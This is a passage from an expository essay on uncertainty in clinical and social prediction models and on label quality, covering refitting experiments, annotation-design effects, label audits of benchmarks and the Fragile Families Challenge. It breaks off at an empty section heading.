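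Most of these simulations draw their training outcomes from the same distribution that they use as the truth. Young's example is an exception because it leaves out part of the population. De Jong and colleagues, and Toure and Stephens, introduce wrong labels but count the result as noise. For a physician who wants to know whether a patient is septic, rather than what will be recorded in the file, a wrong label is an error.

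In the earlier example, 5% of patients with the same readings had sepsis, but randomly flipping one label in ten raised the recorded share to 14%. Three networks trained on a million such records will all predict about 14%, so they will barely disagree. A perfect second-order method would also show almost no ignorance, because it measures ignorance about the distribution of the recorded labels, not about how many patients had sepsis.

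Selection has the same effect. In the wildfire study, fires were so rare, about 5 for every 10 million cases without fire, that the developers had to balance the data, training on one fire for every two cases without fire. By the odds calculation used for the sepsis ward, a 50% prediction from such a model corresponds to roughly one in a million in the full data. Kondylatos and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, and their forecasts can still rank places by danger. But ten networks trained on the balanced data would all agree on 50%, so their agreement would not reveal the mismatch.

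Researchers can simulate faulty records, but they have to decide what kind of fault to include, and real files seldom come with that information. A second-order method can represent doubt about the faults only if somebody specifies it. If an auditor thinks the flip rate is between 0% and 10%, for example, a developer could correct the three networks for rates of 0%, 5% and 10%. The networks would then predict 14%, 10% and 5%, and their disagreement would reflect doubt about the labels.

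## Refitting experiments: 59,400 models for the same 100 patients

Hospitals don't have the known truth that a simulation needs, but they can retrain a model with one thing different, such as the sample, the method or the source of the records, and see how much a patient's predicted risk changes. Barreñada and colleagues did this on a large scale for patients with an ovarian tumour that might be malignant. Doctors use the predicted risk to help decide whether to refer a patient to a specialised cancer surgeon.

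### The experiment

The data came from 1,122 patients who had surgery at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium between 1999 and 2015. The researchers set 100 of them aside, and every model predicted risks for those same 100 patients.

The models used six features: age, the tumour's largest diameter, the share of it that is solid tissue, whether both ovaries have tumours, whether the tumour has small projections with blood flow, and the level of CA125, a protein in the blood. The preferred model was a logistic regression that allowed curved relationships for the four numerical features. A standard formula gives a minimum of 359 training patients for this model, so a sample of 400 would normally count as adequate.

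The researchers then varied the following:

- **Modelling choices (33 variants).** 27 were logistic regressions, which differed in whether they treated numbers as straight lines, curves or categories, whether they dropped weak features and whether they shrank the coefficients. The other six used random forests or XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees.
- **Measurement (6 variants).** Tumour size came from either diameters or volumes, and there were three ways of handling missing CA125 values.
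- **Hospital (3 variants).** The training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

This makes 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 combinations. The researchers trained each on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models, and repeated this for sample sizes of 400, 2,000 and 10,000.

They used two measures for each patient. The *95% range* is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the patient's estimated risks. *Decision uncertainty* is the share of models that disagree with the majority about whether the risk reaches 10%, a common threshold for this decision, so it can't exceed 50%. If 30 of 100 models put a patient's risk at 10% or more, decision uncertainty is 30%.

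### What moved the predictions

When only the sample changed, the preferred model's average range fell from 0.22 with 400 training patients to 0.10 with 2,000 and 0.04 with 10,000. When everything changed, it fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. With 10,000 training patients, 11% of models still disagreed with the majority decision on average, and one patient's estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

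The supplement separates the sources:

| What varies | Models compared | Average range, 400 training patients | Average range, 10,000 | Decision uncertainty, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Modelling choices | 33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 5% |
| Measurement | 6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 4% |
| Hospital | 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Everything | 59,400 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 11% |

The rows for sample, measurement and hospital are for logistic regression. Tree-based methods depended much more on the sample. With 10,000 training patients, the average range from sampling alone was 0.17 for random forests and 0.14 for XGBoost, compared with 0.04 for logistic regression.

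The ranges also aren't directly comparable, because a few values usually span less than many. With a normal distribution, three values span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, while the middle 95% of 100 values spans about 3.7. A rough correction gives standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 for the hospital, 0.05 for modelling choices, 0.04 for measurement and 0.01 for the sample. The hospital may therefore matter most, although three hospitals are too few to be sure. The decision uncertainty for the hospital also suggests this. Among three models, the share that disagrees with the majority is either zero or one third, so an average of 8% means that one hospital's model contradicted the other two in roughly a quarter of cases.

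### Same accuracy, different risks

The average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic) stayed at 0.92 or 0.93 throughout. AUROC is the chance that a model estimates a higher risk for a random patient with a malignant tumour than for a random patient with a benign one. It can stay the same while individual risk estimates change, because it summarises all the patients together.

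Suppose two findings, A and B, are independent and each occurs in half of all patients. The risk of cancer is 1% with neither finding, 11% with one and 37% with both. A model that receives only finding A correctly predicts 24% for patients who have it and 6% for the rest. A model that receives only B does the same for B. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC. But for the half of patients who have exactly one finding, one model predicts 24% and the other 6%, so a 10% threshold leads to opposite advice.

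This is the reference class problem again, since each model is right about the group it defines. Doctors have faced it for decades. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) collects earlier cases, including a comparison of two breast cancer risk estimates in 491 women with a family history of the disease. The correlation between the estimates was only 0.55, and the researchers suggested that it might be best to give women both. Dekkers and Mulder (2020) argue in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities* that perfect prediction for individuals will fail.

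Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for a population even if its risk estimates for individual patients are unstable. This is right in principle, but their models varied more in quality than the average AUROC suggests. They also calculated relative utility, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than the best simple rule (refer everyone or refer no one). Across the models trained on 10,000 patients, the median was 0.18, but the values ran from −1.5 to 0.84. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from models that do worse than a simple rule, which a hospital should reject after testing. The study doesn't report how much of the spread would remain without them.

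A smaller experiment suggests that some would. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five kinds of model on data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The AUROC ranged only from 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 3% from a random forest and 37% from a neural network. The random forest was poorly calibrated, which explains part of that gap. Ordinary logistic regression and a version with shrunken coefficients gave much closer estimates, but for another patient these were 1.1% and 2.8%, on either side of the 2% threshold doctors use for this diagnosis.

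### Ten thousand patients from a thousand records

Leuven didn't have 10,000 patients to train on, so for the larger samples Barreñada and colleagues fitted a statistical description of each hospital's real records and used it to generate 100,000 artificial patients per hospital. The artificial data reproduced most distributions and correlations well, but the share of solid tissue less well. At a training size of 400, the researchers could also run the full experiment on real records, and the average range was again 0.46.

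But artificial patients add no information about real ones. The range of 0.04 describes how closely models agree about the artificial Leuven population, which would have been different if other patients had come to the hospital. The figure is a reasonable forecast of the range with 10,000 real training patients, but it doesn't describe how well we can estimate these risks from the 1,022 real training records. If the range shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 0.14 with 1,022 patients.

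The same problem affects the comparison between hospitals. Each artificial population preserves the chance features of about 1,000 real patients, and generating more cases can't average them out. By a rough calculation, this alone would produce an average range of about 0.06 across three hospitals with the same kind of patients. The observed range was 0.11, so real differences probably account for most of it, but not all.

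In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem by using the real records of about 3.9 million patients in England. They started from a model with the same features as QRISK2, which English family doctors used to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and added more information step by step. For women with a risk of 9% to 10% in the first model, the average 95% confidence interval was only 9.1% to 9.9%. After all the changes, the middle 95% of these women had risks from 4.4% to 16.3%. Harrell's C, the counterpart of the AUROC for the time until an event, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. So the main result from Leuven, that model choices can matter far more than sampling when the dataset is large, doesn't depend on artificial data.

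### Which models belong in the comparison?

Barreñada and colleagues gave all 594 combinations equal weight. Logistic regression supplied 27 of every 33 models because the researchers included more variants of it. If they had added another 20 kinds of random forest, the 11% would have changed even though they had no new information about the patients.

One variant is hard to defend because it replaced a missing CA125 value with the median for patients with the same outcome, which is target leakage. A third of all the models used this method. CA125 was missing for 26 of the 100 test patients, and if the researchers filled those gaps in the same way, as their general procedure implies, the filled-in values gave the models information about the outcomes they were supposed to predict. In the supplement, the AUROC reached 0.98 when the handling of the data varied but never exceeded 0.95 when only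 the sample varied, which is consistent with such leakage.

Other variants, such as splitting age at the median, are merely bad practice. They should still be included when estimating how much published models might disagree, because van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, in *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, call the current state of applied clinical prediction poor and say that many developers use suboptimal methods. These variants should be left out if the aim is to find out what a careful analyst could still get wrong.

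Other omissions could have made the estimate of uncertainty too low. All 59,400 models used the same six features, whereas Pate and colleagues began by adding new ones. Barreñada and colleagues were also limited to the alternative measurements in the old records. They believe they underestimated the total uncertainty, which is plausible for real-world differences in measurement but less clear for modelling choices.

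### Two kinds of disagreement

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) define instability more narrowly. They measure only estimation uncertainty and explicitly set aside differences between competing methods.

In one simulation, a patient had a true risk of about 50%. Models trained on different samples of 100 people produced risk estimates for that patient ranging from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 people per sample, estimates for a patient with a 50% risk varied by about 10 percentage points either way.

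Developers with a single real dataset can approximate this test by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own records, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Then they repeat every step of developing the model and predict again for the original patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, recommend at least 200 repetitions. In their example, which used records of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, the bootstrap models gave predictions of 15% to 25% for a patient with a 20% risk of dying within 30 days. When they developed the model on only 500 of these people, the corresponding range was about 0 to 80%, yet the c-statistic was slightly higher, at 0.82 instead of 0.80.

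Riley and colleagues say developers could also vary the modelling choices in each repetition, but that this is usually unnecessary or uninformative. They treat differences between hospitals and countries as a question of whether a model transfers rather than whether it is stable. Barreñada and colleagues count all these sources of variation as epistemic uncertainty.

I think both are right, but about different questions. Sampling variation has a known mechanism, so the share of samples that would reverse a decision estimates a probability. Nobody draws analysts' choices at random from a defined population, so the 0.39 is better read as a sensitivity analysis than as a confidence interval. It shows how much depends on choices that patients and doctors never see. The 11% is not the probability that a decision is wrong.

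Evidence can also settle some disagreements between models. In the study by Pate and colleagues, the largest change came from including the calendar year, because the rate of cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year. If that trend is real, a model that ignores it overestimates today's risks, and the gap between the two models is an error to correct. Pate and colleagues want further checks on whether changes in record-keeping contributed to the trend. In the Malmö data, 23% of the tumours were malignant, compared with 50% in Rome. If nothing else differed, a patient with a 10% risk in Malmö would have a 27% risk in Rome. A doctor in Leuven can use data from local patients to find out which model fits better, so she doesn't have to treat the two as equally plausible.

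Even for sampling variation alone, it is hard to say how much is too much. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express it as a number of patients. If the estimated risk is p and its variance across samples is V, the effective sample size is

$$N^* = \frac{p(1-p)}{V}$$

This is the number of patients with identical features whose outcomes one would have to count to get an equally precise estimate. An estimated risk of 30% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points corresponds to 84 patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might withhold predictions that correspond to fewer than 10 patients. This threshold is lenient, since it would allow a 30% risk with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

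Developers can also try to make models more stable, which is the aim of the training method in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026). But a stable model can still be wrong, like the straight line fitted to a curve.

### Damaging the training data on purpose

In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) tested what happens when the records themselves get worse, which none of the experiments above shows. They trained four kinds of classifier to identify which of three viruses a short piece of DNA came from: an adenovirus, the virus that causes COVID-19 or the one that causes SARS. The training data were 5,869 simulated pieces, each 101 letters long, which they damaged step by step. The 6,000 test pieces stayed the same throughout.

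The main experiment changed each letter of the training data with a given probability. Accuracy fell steadily in all four classifiers until that probability reached about 0.75, then collapsed. From that point on, almost every prediction was "adenovirus".

Karr and Ruane didn't expect a breaking point and don't explain why it occurs where it does. It may occur at a probability of 0.75 because DNA has four letters. If a changed letter is equally likely to become any of the other three, then at 0.75 each position has a 1 in 4 chance of holding any given letter, whatever it held before, and the training data are pure noise. This would also explain why the collapse came at the same point when the researchers started from data they had already damaged.

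Agreement between the classifiers matters more for uncertainty estimates. It was high when the damage was light, because the classifiers were mostly right. It dropped around 0.75, then rose again because they were all wrong in the same way. Someone who judged the predictions only by the models' agreement could have mistaken the worst training data for good data.

Uneven damage caused a different error. When Karr and Ruane damaged the training data for two viruses and left the third clean, predictions shifted towards the third. They suggest this happened because clean test pieces looked more like the clean training data than like noise. A hospital that records one disease carefully and similar ones carelessly might see the same shift.

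Adding good but irrelevant data could also do harm. When Karr and Ruane added about 490 pieces of DNA from other viruses and bacteria, their neural network stopped predicting SARS. It assigned 1,863 of the 6,000 test pieces to a human papillomavirus, although none came from one. The network had only one hidden unit per layer. At the same level, the random forest assigned only six test pieces to an irrelevant source.

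The study covers one scientific problem, and the researchers repeated only the main experiment, so the exact breaking point is weak evidence about hospital records. They could measure every loss of accuracy because their test data stayed clean and they knew the source of each piece. With real records, someone first has to find out which labels are wrong.

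## Labelling experiments and audits of existing datasets

Researchers can test how labels go wrong by collecting new labels for the same cases and varying how they ask for them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) paid 917 people in the United States to judge whether tweets from a set of 3,000 contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples but was randomly assigned one of five task layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

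| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

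Every layout showed the same tweets, and annotators were assigned to layouts at random, so only the layout or chance can explain the differences.

How much could luck explain? Suppose the share of tweets that a person calls hate speech has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people. With about 180 people per layout, the difference between two layouts then has a standard error of 1.6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest hate speech shares, 6.7 points, is about four times that, so the layout very probably matters. The gap of 1.4 points between the two layouts with two screens per tweet is much less convincing. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for it, which is hard to square with the percentages, since treating all 17,950 labels as independent gives only about 2.1. (Comparing the labels tweet by tweet would raise this figure somewhat, but allowing for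 differences between annotators would normally lower it.)

Random assignment doesn't show which layout gives the right answer, or why the answers differ. On a single screen, people may tick one box and move on, or they may think too hard about the difference between the two categories. People who go through 50 tweets twice may get tired. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

They also describe an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2022), in which the single screen produced more offensive-language labels than two screens did (40% compared with 34% to 35%). In the 2023 experiment, it produced the fewest. Layout affected the labels in both experiments, but in opposite directions, so a developer can't correct for a single screen by adding a few percentage points.

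### From labels to models

Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to such tasks. They used 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. They compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

For offensive language, the four models trained on layouts with more than one screen agreed closely with each other, at 0.86 to 0.90. The single-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. Chance should affect all five models about equally, so the layout is the more likely cause. For hate speech, every pair scored between 0.75 and 0.84, and no layout stood out. It would help to compare two models trained on separate sets of labels collected with the same layout, but the experiment doesn't do this.

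Contrary to expectation, models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, and no layout was clearly best. The single-screen layout gave the worst models for offensive language, yet its test labels were the easiest to predict for hate speech. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right. This measure can stay almost the same when a layout makes annotators slightly more willing to say yes, much as the AUROC stayed the same for ovarian tumours while individual risk estimates changed.

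The researchers deliberately picked many tweets on which earlier annotators disagreed. The layout would probably matter less in a random sample, which would have more clear-cut cases.

Kern and colleagues offer two ways to classify the layout's effect on the labels. If each tweet has one true label, the layout causes label error. If the layouts are equally valid, changing the layout creates a distribution shift even if the tweets stay the same.

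### The same tweets, labelled by machines

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new human annotators yet, but Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven large language models. They used 12 designs, which varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately and in which order, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Each model labelled all the tweets three times under each design.

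When nothing changed between runs, the labels were very consistent, with a median kappa (which also measures agreement beyond chance) of 0.91. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76, and agreement with the human majority was only 0.54. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

A developer who runs one prompt three times can get nearly the same labels each time even if they are inaccurate. The 95% interval for the share of offensive tweets extends 1.5 percentage points either side of the estimate when it includes only sampling error, 11.1 points when it also includes variation between runs and designs, and 12.8 points when it includes the choice of model as well. Like the ranges for the 59,400 tumour models, the wider intervals are best read as a sensitivity analysis.

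Reiter and colleagues conclude that language models are more sensitive to task design than people are. The standard deviation of the shares across designs was 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points for the models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across the five human layouts. But the people and the models didn't face the same design changes. Only the models had to judge six tweets at once, and this batching alone lowered the share of tweets they labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average.

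Correcting for the design would be difficult, because batching raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. The models' stated confidence does not solve the problem either. It was a better guide to whether a model would repeat its own label than to whether people would agree with that label, and asking for it raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

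### When trained experts disagree

Labelling can be difficult even when experts label facts. In occupation coding, trained staff read survey respondents' descriptions of their jobs, often only two to four words long, and assign each one to one of several hundred official categories.

*How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (Massing, Wasmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the codes that German coding agencies had assigned to the same answers. At the four-digit level of the classification, the kappa between agencies was only about 0.5, and some differences were systematic. The agencies also disagreed about which answers were impossible to code. Gruber and colleagues report that, in this study, two experts from different institutes agreed 57% of the time, while two from the same institute agreed about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute.

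The gap between these rates matters more than their level. If all experts had the same habits and made the same kinds of mistakes, the rates would be the same wherever the second expert worked. The drop of 14 to 27 points therefore gives an idea of how much the institutes' own rules affect the rates.

If a model coded exactly like an expert from one institute, experts at another would agree with it about 57% of the time and might count the other 43% of its codes as errors. A few hundred answers coded by both institutes would show where they code differently.

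Automatic occupational coding tools lose much of their accuracy on data from outside their training databases. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) review existing tools and report accuracies of 46% to 79% on held-out cases from the tools' own training databases. Three tools tested on outside data scored only 17%, 20% and 26%, and one of these had scored 65% on its own data. Coding habits can't explain the whole drop, since outside data also differ in the length of the answers, the words people use and the jobs they have.

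Langezaal and colleagues built a system that doesn't need expert-coded examples. It looks up relevant entries in the official index of occupations and passes them to a language model, which picks the code. On 36,062 job descriptions from the AsiaLymph study, it agreed with the recorded code 42.6% of the time. Human coders of the same material agree with each other only 51% to 56% of the time.

How much these disagreements matter depends on what the codes are used for. Langezaal and colleagues used theirs to look up workers' exposure to harmful substances, and the exposure was right in 89.9% to 98.6% of cases. Confusing two kinds of welder has little effect on the result if both breathe the same fumes. However, if most jobs involve no exposure to a given substance, a system can score well by assigning "none" to most of them. In the German comparison, social status scores derived from the codes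 had a satisfactory reliability of 0.82 to 0.90.

### Mistake, unclear case or difference of opinion?

Low agreement between annotators doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers to distinguish five sources of trouble. The examples below are invented.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
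|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired coder picks the wrong line from a list | Retrain annotators or give them feedback |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the case | The guide doesn't say whether an apprentice baker is a baker | Improve the guide |
| Impossibility | The data don't settle the case | The survey answer is just "manager" | Process the raw data differently or drop the case |
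| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values or beliefs | People differ on whether a joke is offensive | Define the concept more narrowly |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator gives the answer | A language model rates which reply people would prefer | Remove those annotators |

A project manager who mistakes one source of uncertainty for another will choose the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated all labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay many annotators. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, new annotators would disagree just as much.

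Two simple checks can help distinguish the sources of uncertainty. One is to give annotators the same case again some weeks later. An annotator who changes their answer was probably careless or unsure, while one who repeats an unpopular answer more likely holds a different view or follows a different rule. The other is to offer a "cannot tell" button, which separates cases with too little information from cases with unclear instructions.

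Harvey and colleagues treat labelling as measurement. A team defines a concept, builds an instrument for it (the guide, the screen and the annotators), applies the instrument and checks the results. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the intended concept. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because they may all misread the guide in the same way.

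Trying to increase agreement between annotators can make labels less useful. One interviewee's team labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and had trouble deciding whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times. They chose to label longer passages, expecting higher agreement. But each passage then counted only once, so the labels no longer showed how often a lawyer had repeated a stereotype, and repetition may well influence a jury. Ten interviews can't show how common such trade-offs are, but this example shows why a high kappa isn't enough to establish that labels are useful.

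### What a majority vote removes

Many teams collect several labels per case and keep only the most common one. This works well for random mistakes. If three doctors each read a scan correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time.

Majority voting works badly when the developer needs to know how much people disagree. Suppose 30% of people find a certain kind of tweet hateful. Only 22% of randomly drawn panels of three will have a majority for "hateful", and almost no panels of 51 will. A model trained on the majority labels learns to predict about 22% with panels of three and close to zero with panels of 51, so adding annotators moves its prediction further from the true 30%. Larger panels also remove almost all the noise from the labels, although people still disagree about the tweets.

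Small panels also make the final label partly random. If 60% of people find a tweet hateful, two separate panels of three will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the majority labels from different layouts had an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Panels this small would account for some of that disagreement even if the layout had no effect.

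Gruber and colleagues would treat the whole set of votes as the outcome. They add that the votes aren't independent, because some annotators are stricter than others, some are less consistent, and volunteers may choose which images to label. A model can include such differences, but it needs enough labels from each person to estimate them.

The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H, which Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. They collected about 50 labels for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. Networks trained on the full spread of labels for each image did better on unfamiliar images than networks trained on a single label per image. In 2022, Barbara Plank proposed the name "human label variation" for disagreement that carries this kind of information.

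If 60% of people see a cat in a blurry photograph and 40% see a dog, the split predicts what the next person will say, but the share of such photographs that actually show cats may not be 60%. The photograph shows a real animal, and a sharper picture would probably reveal which one it is, just as a lactate test separates patients who otherwise look alike. Other labels, such as whether a joke is offensive, have no comparable measurement that would settle them.

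### How many labels are wrong?

For photographs, at least, an auditor can look for plain mistakes. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They trained a model, picked out the examples where it confidently contradicted the recorded label, and showed each one to five crowdworkers. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, including about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

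These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the model did not flag as likely errors, and those can include mistakes it had learned. Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger networks reproduced the labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones. On a test set with somewhat more wrong labels, a larger network can therefore score higher than a smaller one that classifies more of the pictures correctly.

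More recent audits have also found many errors in the question sets that researchers use to compare language models. Aryo Gema and colleagues (2025) had experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error. The same year, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. When the exam's makers commissioned their own review of its biology, chemistry and health questions, the reviewers disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

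The datasets differ in difficulty and the auditors used different standards, so these figures should not be read as a trend. The two results for Humanity's Last Exam show how much the standard can affect the figure, even when two audits cover similar questions.

In *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues recoded Dutch answers from a European survey on ageing with a program called CASCOT and used its codes as the benchmark. Even at the broadest level of the classification, they found errors in 28% of the codes for people's last job and 30% for their current one. But the program can also be wrong, so the rate of disagreement may differ from the survey's error rate. If the survey's codes were wrong 10% of the time and the program's 20%, independently of each other, they would differ in about 28% of cases (leaving aside the few where both made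 the same mistake). They would also differ in 28% of cases if the program were perfect and the survey's codes were wrong 28% of the time.

Auditors need a standard that is better than the labels they are checking, such as a biopsy to check a diagnosis made from a scan, or a longer interview to check a recorded job title. This standard costs too much to use on every case, so they usually apply it to a sample. For hate speech there may be no such standard. An auditor can check whether annotators followed the definition and whether the right people were asked, but a second opinion on a borderline tweet is no more authoritative than the first.

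Auditors now often get help from models, which brings a new risk. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever (2026)*, a project to relabel ImageNet, uses a tool in which one model suggests boxes and another suggests labels. In a later verification phase, annotators see a multimodal language model's predictions next to the description of each class. They can assign several labels to one object, so a picture no longer has to have a single right answer. The suggestions save a lot of searching, but Kern and colleagues warn that people who review suggested labels may rely on them too much. If so, the new labels will partly repeat the models' mistakes, and models of the same kind will look more accurate than they are.

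### Building ImageNet a second time

Researchers can also audit a dataset by repeating the whole process that produced it, instead of checking its old labels. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test images from the photo site Flickr, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggested that years of competition on the old test set had not simply produced models tuned to it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models failed to generalize even to this small change.

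Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried to make their new ImageNet test set as hard as the original. They asked roughly ten crowdworkers whether each image showed the class in question, then chose new images so that the share of workers who said yes matched the share for the old ones. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed that this matching was biased, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true share.

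Suppose, for example, that 90% of workers would accept a clear image and 50% would accept a murky one. In the old test set 80% of the images are clear, but only 20% of the new candidates are. Suppose also that seven of ten workers accepted one image from each source. The old image is probably a clear one that drew unusually strict workers, while the new image is probably a murky one that drew unusually lenient workers. By Bayes' rule, the expected share of all workers who would accept the image is about 76% for the old one and 54% for the new one. The new image is therefore probably harder, even though both have the same recorded acceptance rate.

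After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Most of the models' apparent weakness came from noise in measuring how hard the pictures were.

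## Observation of real predictions: a contest, hospitals and changing populations

Predicting events in a person's life differs from recognizing a dog in a photograph because the events haven't happened yet. In 2017, researchers at Princeton University ran a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone could make such predictions.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the contest's design in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and the children, and visited the families' homes, which produced 12,942 variables on 4,242 families by the time the children were nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, material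 hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

The organisers scored 160 teams with R², which is 0 for predicting the training average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.19 means the root mean squared error is only 10% smaller than it would be if every prediction were the average. A simple model with four variables did only somewhat worse than the winners. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine.

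A low R² is harder to interpret for yes-or-no outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that 23% of caregivers in the training data had job training but only 6% of families experienced eviction, so the R² scores for the two outcomes aren't comparable. Suppose a model correctly identifies a tenth of families as having a 22% risk of eviction and the rest as having a risk of about 4%. Its R² would be only 0.05, but a housing charity might find the model quite useful.

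The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the team's method. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton University (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

### Forty families

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They deliberately picked many children whose grades were far above or below the best prediction, along with some whose grades were close to it. The lead interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

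They divide the expected squared error into irreducible error, which is the noise averaged over the population, and learning error, which combines the variance of the fit and the squared bias. The interviews suggest what the noise consists of.

Some of the prediction error came from events after the last interview at age nine. Bella (all names are pseudonyms) had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and spent one term studying in the basement, where he often played video games. The study happened to record his grades for that term, which averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a predicted 3.15. His grades recovered once his mother banned him from studying in the basement.

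Other important facts were available by age nine, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents lent their address so she could attend a better school. Her average was 3.75, above the predicted 3.04.

Questionnaires can also measure the right thing too coarsely. When Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four answers. Her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police, but the survey couldn't distinguish her from children with mildly distant mothers. The coarse scale added noise, as the cheap thermometer did. Her predicted average was 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

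"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible for this particular task. A study that interviewed families again when the children were 14 would have recorded Bella's loss. Charles's case also suggests changing the outcome to an average over several terms, which would depend less on one bad term.

Learning error was probably large too. The teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would have 500,500 coefficients. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that new variables might raise learning error even as they lower irreducible error.

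The interviews can't show how large each part is. Anyone who knows that a child did badly can usually find a plausible reason, and the families knew, even if the lead interviewer didn't. Many children lose a parent or play video games without failing at school. To learn how much knowing about such events would improve predictions, researchers would have to record them for all the children, including those who did fine. The interviewers found no short list of missing variables that stood out, which is evidence against the idea that sociologists had overlooked a few decisive questions, though 40 families is a small sample.

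### What a shared ceiling shows

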